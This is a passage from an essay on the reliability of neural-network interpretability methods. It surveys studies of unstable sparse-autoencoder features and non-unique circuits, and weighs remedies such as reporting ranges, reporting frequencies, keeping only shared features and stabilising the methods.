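Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, yet the automatic descriptions could still score well. Interactions also add up exactly to the output of a random network, so their accuracy cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but how often an explanation recurs may do so.

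### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit.

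Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. The reverse approach started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of each algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

The network and seeds stayed the same throughout this experiment. The researchers listed all the candidates, so a better optimiser would not have helped. Their criteria don't determine the answer, just as the sparsity loss doesn't determine how to describe x1 + x2.

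Unlike the competing circuits, the sparsest list of interactions for XOR is unique. It contains an OR interaction with an effect of 1 and an AND interaction with an effect of −1, which together mean "at least one, but not both". The list is unique because it doesn't describe how or where the network computes XOR, which is how the circuits differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept explanations that predict a network's behavior and help to control it, or adopt stricter criteria if they want a unique one.

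In larger networks, researchers also have to estimate a circuit from a sample of inputs. They commonly replace the signal through one connection with its value on an altered input, measure the change in the output, average this over many inputs and keep the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, left three language models unchanged and varied the sample, the wording of the prompts, the altered inputs and the settings of the method. Even when they measured a connection's importance exactly, it varied widely from one input to the next. Faster approximations added more variation, and the resulting circuits differed greatly.

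Not all of this variation is error. A model may use different connections for different sentences, in which case a circuit averaged over sentences describes none of them very well. Similarly, when interactions change after a small change to a prompt, the cause could be error or a real change in the model's computation.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that a careful analyst could defend, including the performance measure, circuit size and prompt. The circuits were about two thirds as unstable as random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42), so they carried some information. The paper explicitly does not attribute the instability to random seeds. An analyst who reruns the same method with a new seed could therefore get a reassuring result and still miss most of the uncertainty.

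All these experiments on autoencoders and circuits kept the explained network fixed. They are therefore comparable to Chen and colleagues' two extractions from one BERT network, not to their comparison of BERT-base with BERT-large. They support the worry that explanations contain artefacts of extraction, but they can't show how much of an explanation would stay the same if the network were retrained.

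### What each remedy loses

Researchers have responded by reporting a range or a frequency, keeping only what is shared, or making the explanation method more stable. Two earlier examples show the differences most clearly. In one, a bank's network has an interaction with an effect of 2.5 that nine comparable networks lack. In the other, a single network computes x1 + x2, and the pair's AND effect depends on the split.

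| Remedy | The bank's interaction | The pair in x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a range | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Report a frequency | 1 network in 10 | depends on the optimiser's starting values |
| Keep only what is shared | leaves it out | depends on the other network |
| Stabilise the method | 2.5 every time | the same every time, such as 0 |

A range is the most cautious of these answers. For x1 + x2 it is also the most informative, because it shows that the outputs do not determine a single answer. The range across all the sparsest lists of one network is also much easier to calculate than the range across all accurate neural networks. But one unusual model can widen a range. The bank's auditor would get the same 0 to 2.5 if nine of the ten networks had the interaction, and could not tell from the range which value belongs to the bank's own network. Some methods that Ewald and colleagues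 survey therefore report the distribution of a feature's importance across accurate models, with confidence intervals.

An auditor can learn from a frequency how unusual the interaction is, but not how large it is. Estimating the frequency also takes more compute, since Gerasimov and colleagues needed 96 autoencoders for their estimates. A method with a consistent bias will produce the same artefact with every seed, so a high frequency over seeds shows only that the result doesn't depend on the seed.

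Keeping only shared features gives the tidiest explanation, but it may discard useful ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting set. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. During the extra training, however, some features drifted towards less common directions, which suggests that those directions were useful. Song and colleagues warn that rare features, which this method is most likely to remove, may be critical.

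Pooling features from autoencoders trained with different seeds is still a milder step than Chen and colleagues' requirement that several networks share an interaction. The pooled features all describe the same network, so selecting among them mainly removes features that depend on the autoencoder. Keeping only interactions that several networks share also removes those peculiar to the network under study.

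More stable methods exist for both autoencoders and circuits. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, a ReLU autoencoder with about as many active features as the TopK design had far fewer unstable features (0.3 per cent instead of 9.8), but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83 per cent instead of 89). A third design, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, explained almost as much variance as TopK (88 per cent) with only 3.4 per cent unstable features. For circuits in image networks, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an overlap above 0.95 between the circuits from any two of 40 seeds, even for the least stable classes. Each run uses 1,000 random deletion masks, so individual masks have little influence on the result.

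Readers can easily mistake this kind of stability for a unique answer, as they can when every extraction of interactions starts with all the γ's at zero. For x1 + x2, a less misleading report would give only what all the sparsest lists share, which is that the two variables together add 2 to the output and each adds 1 when the other is masked.
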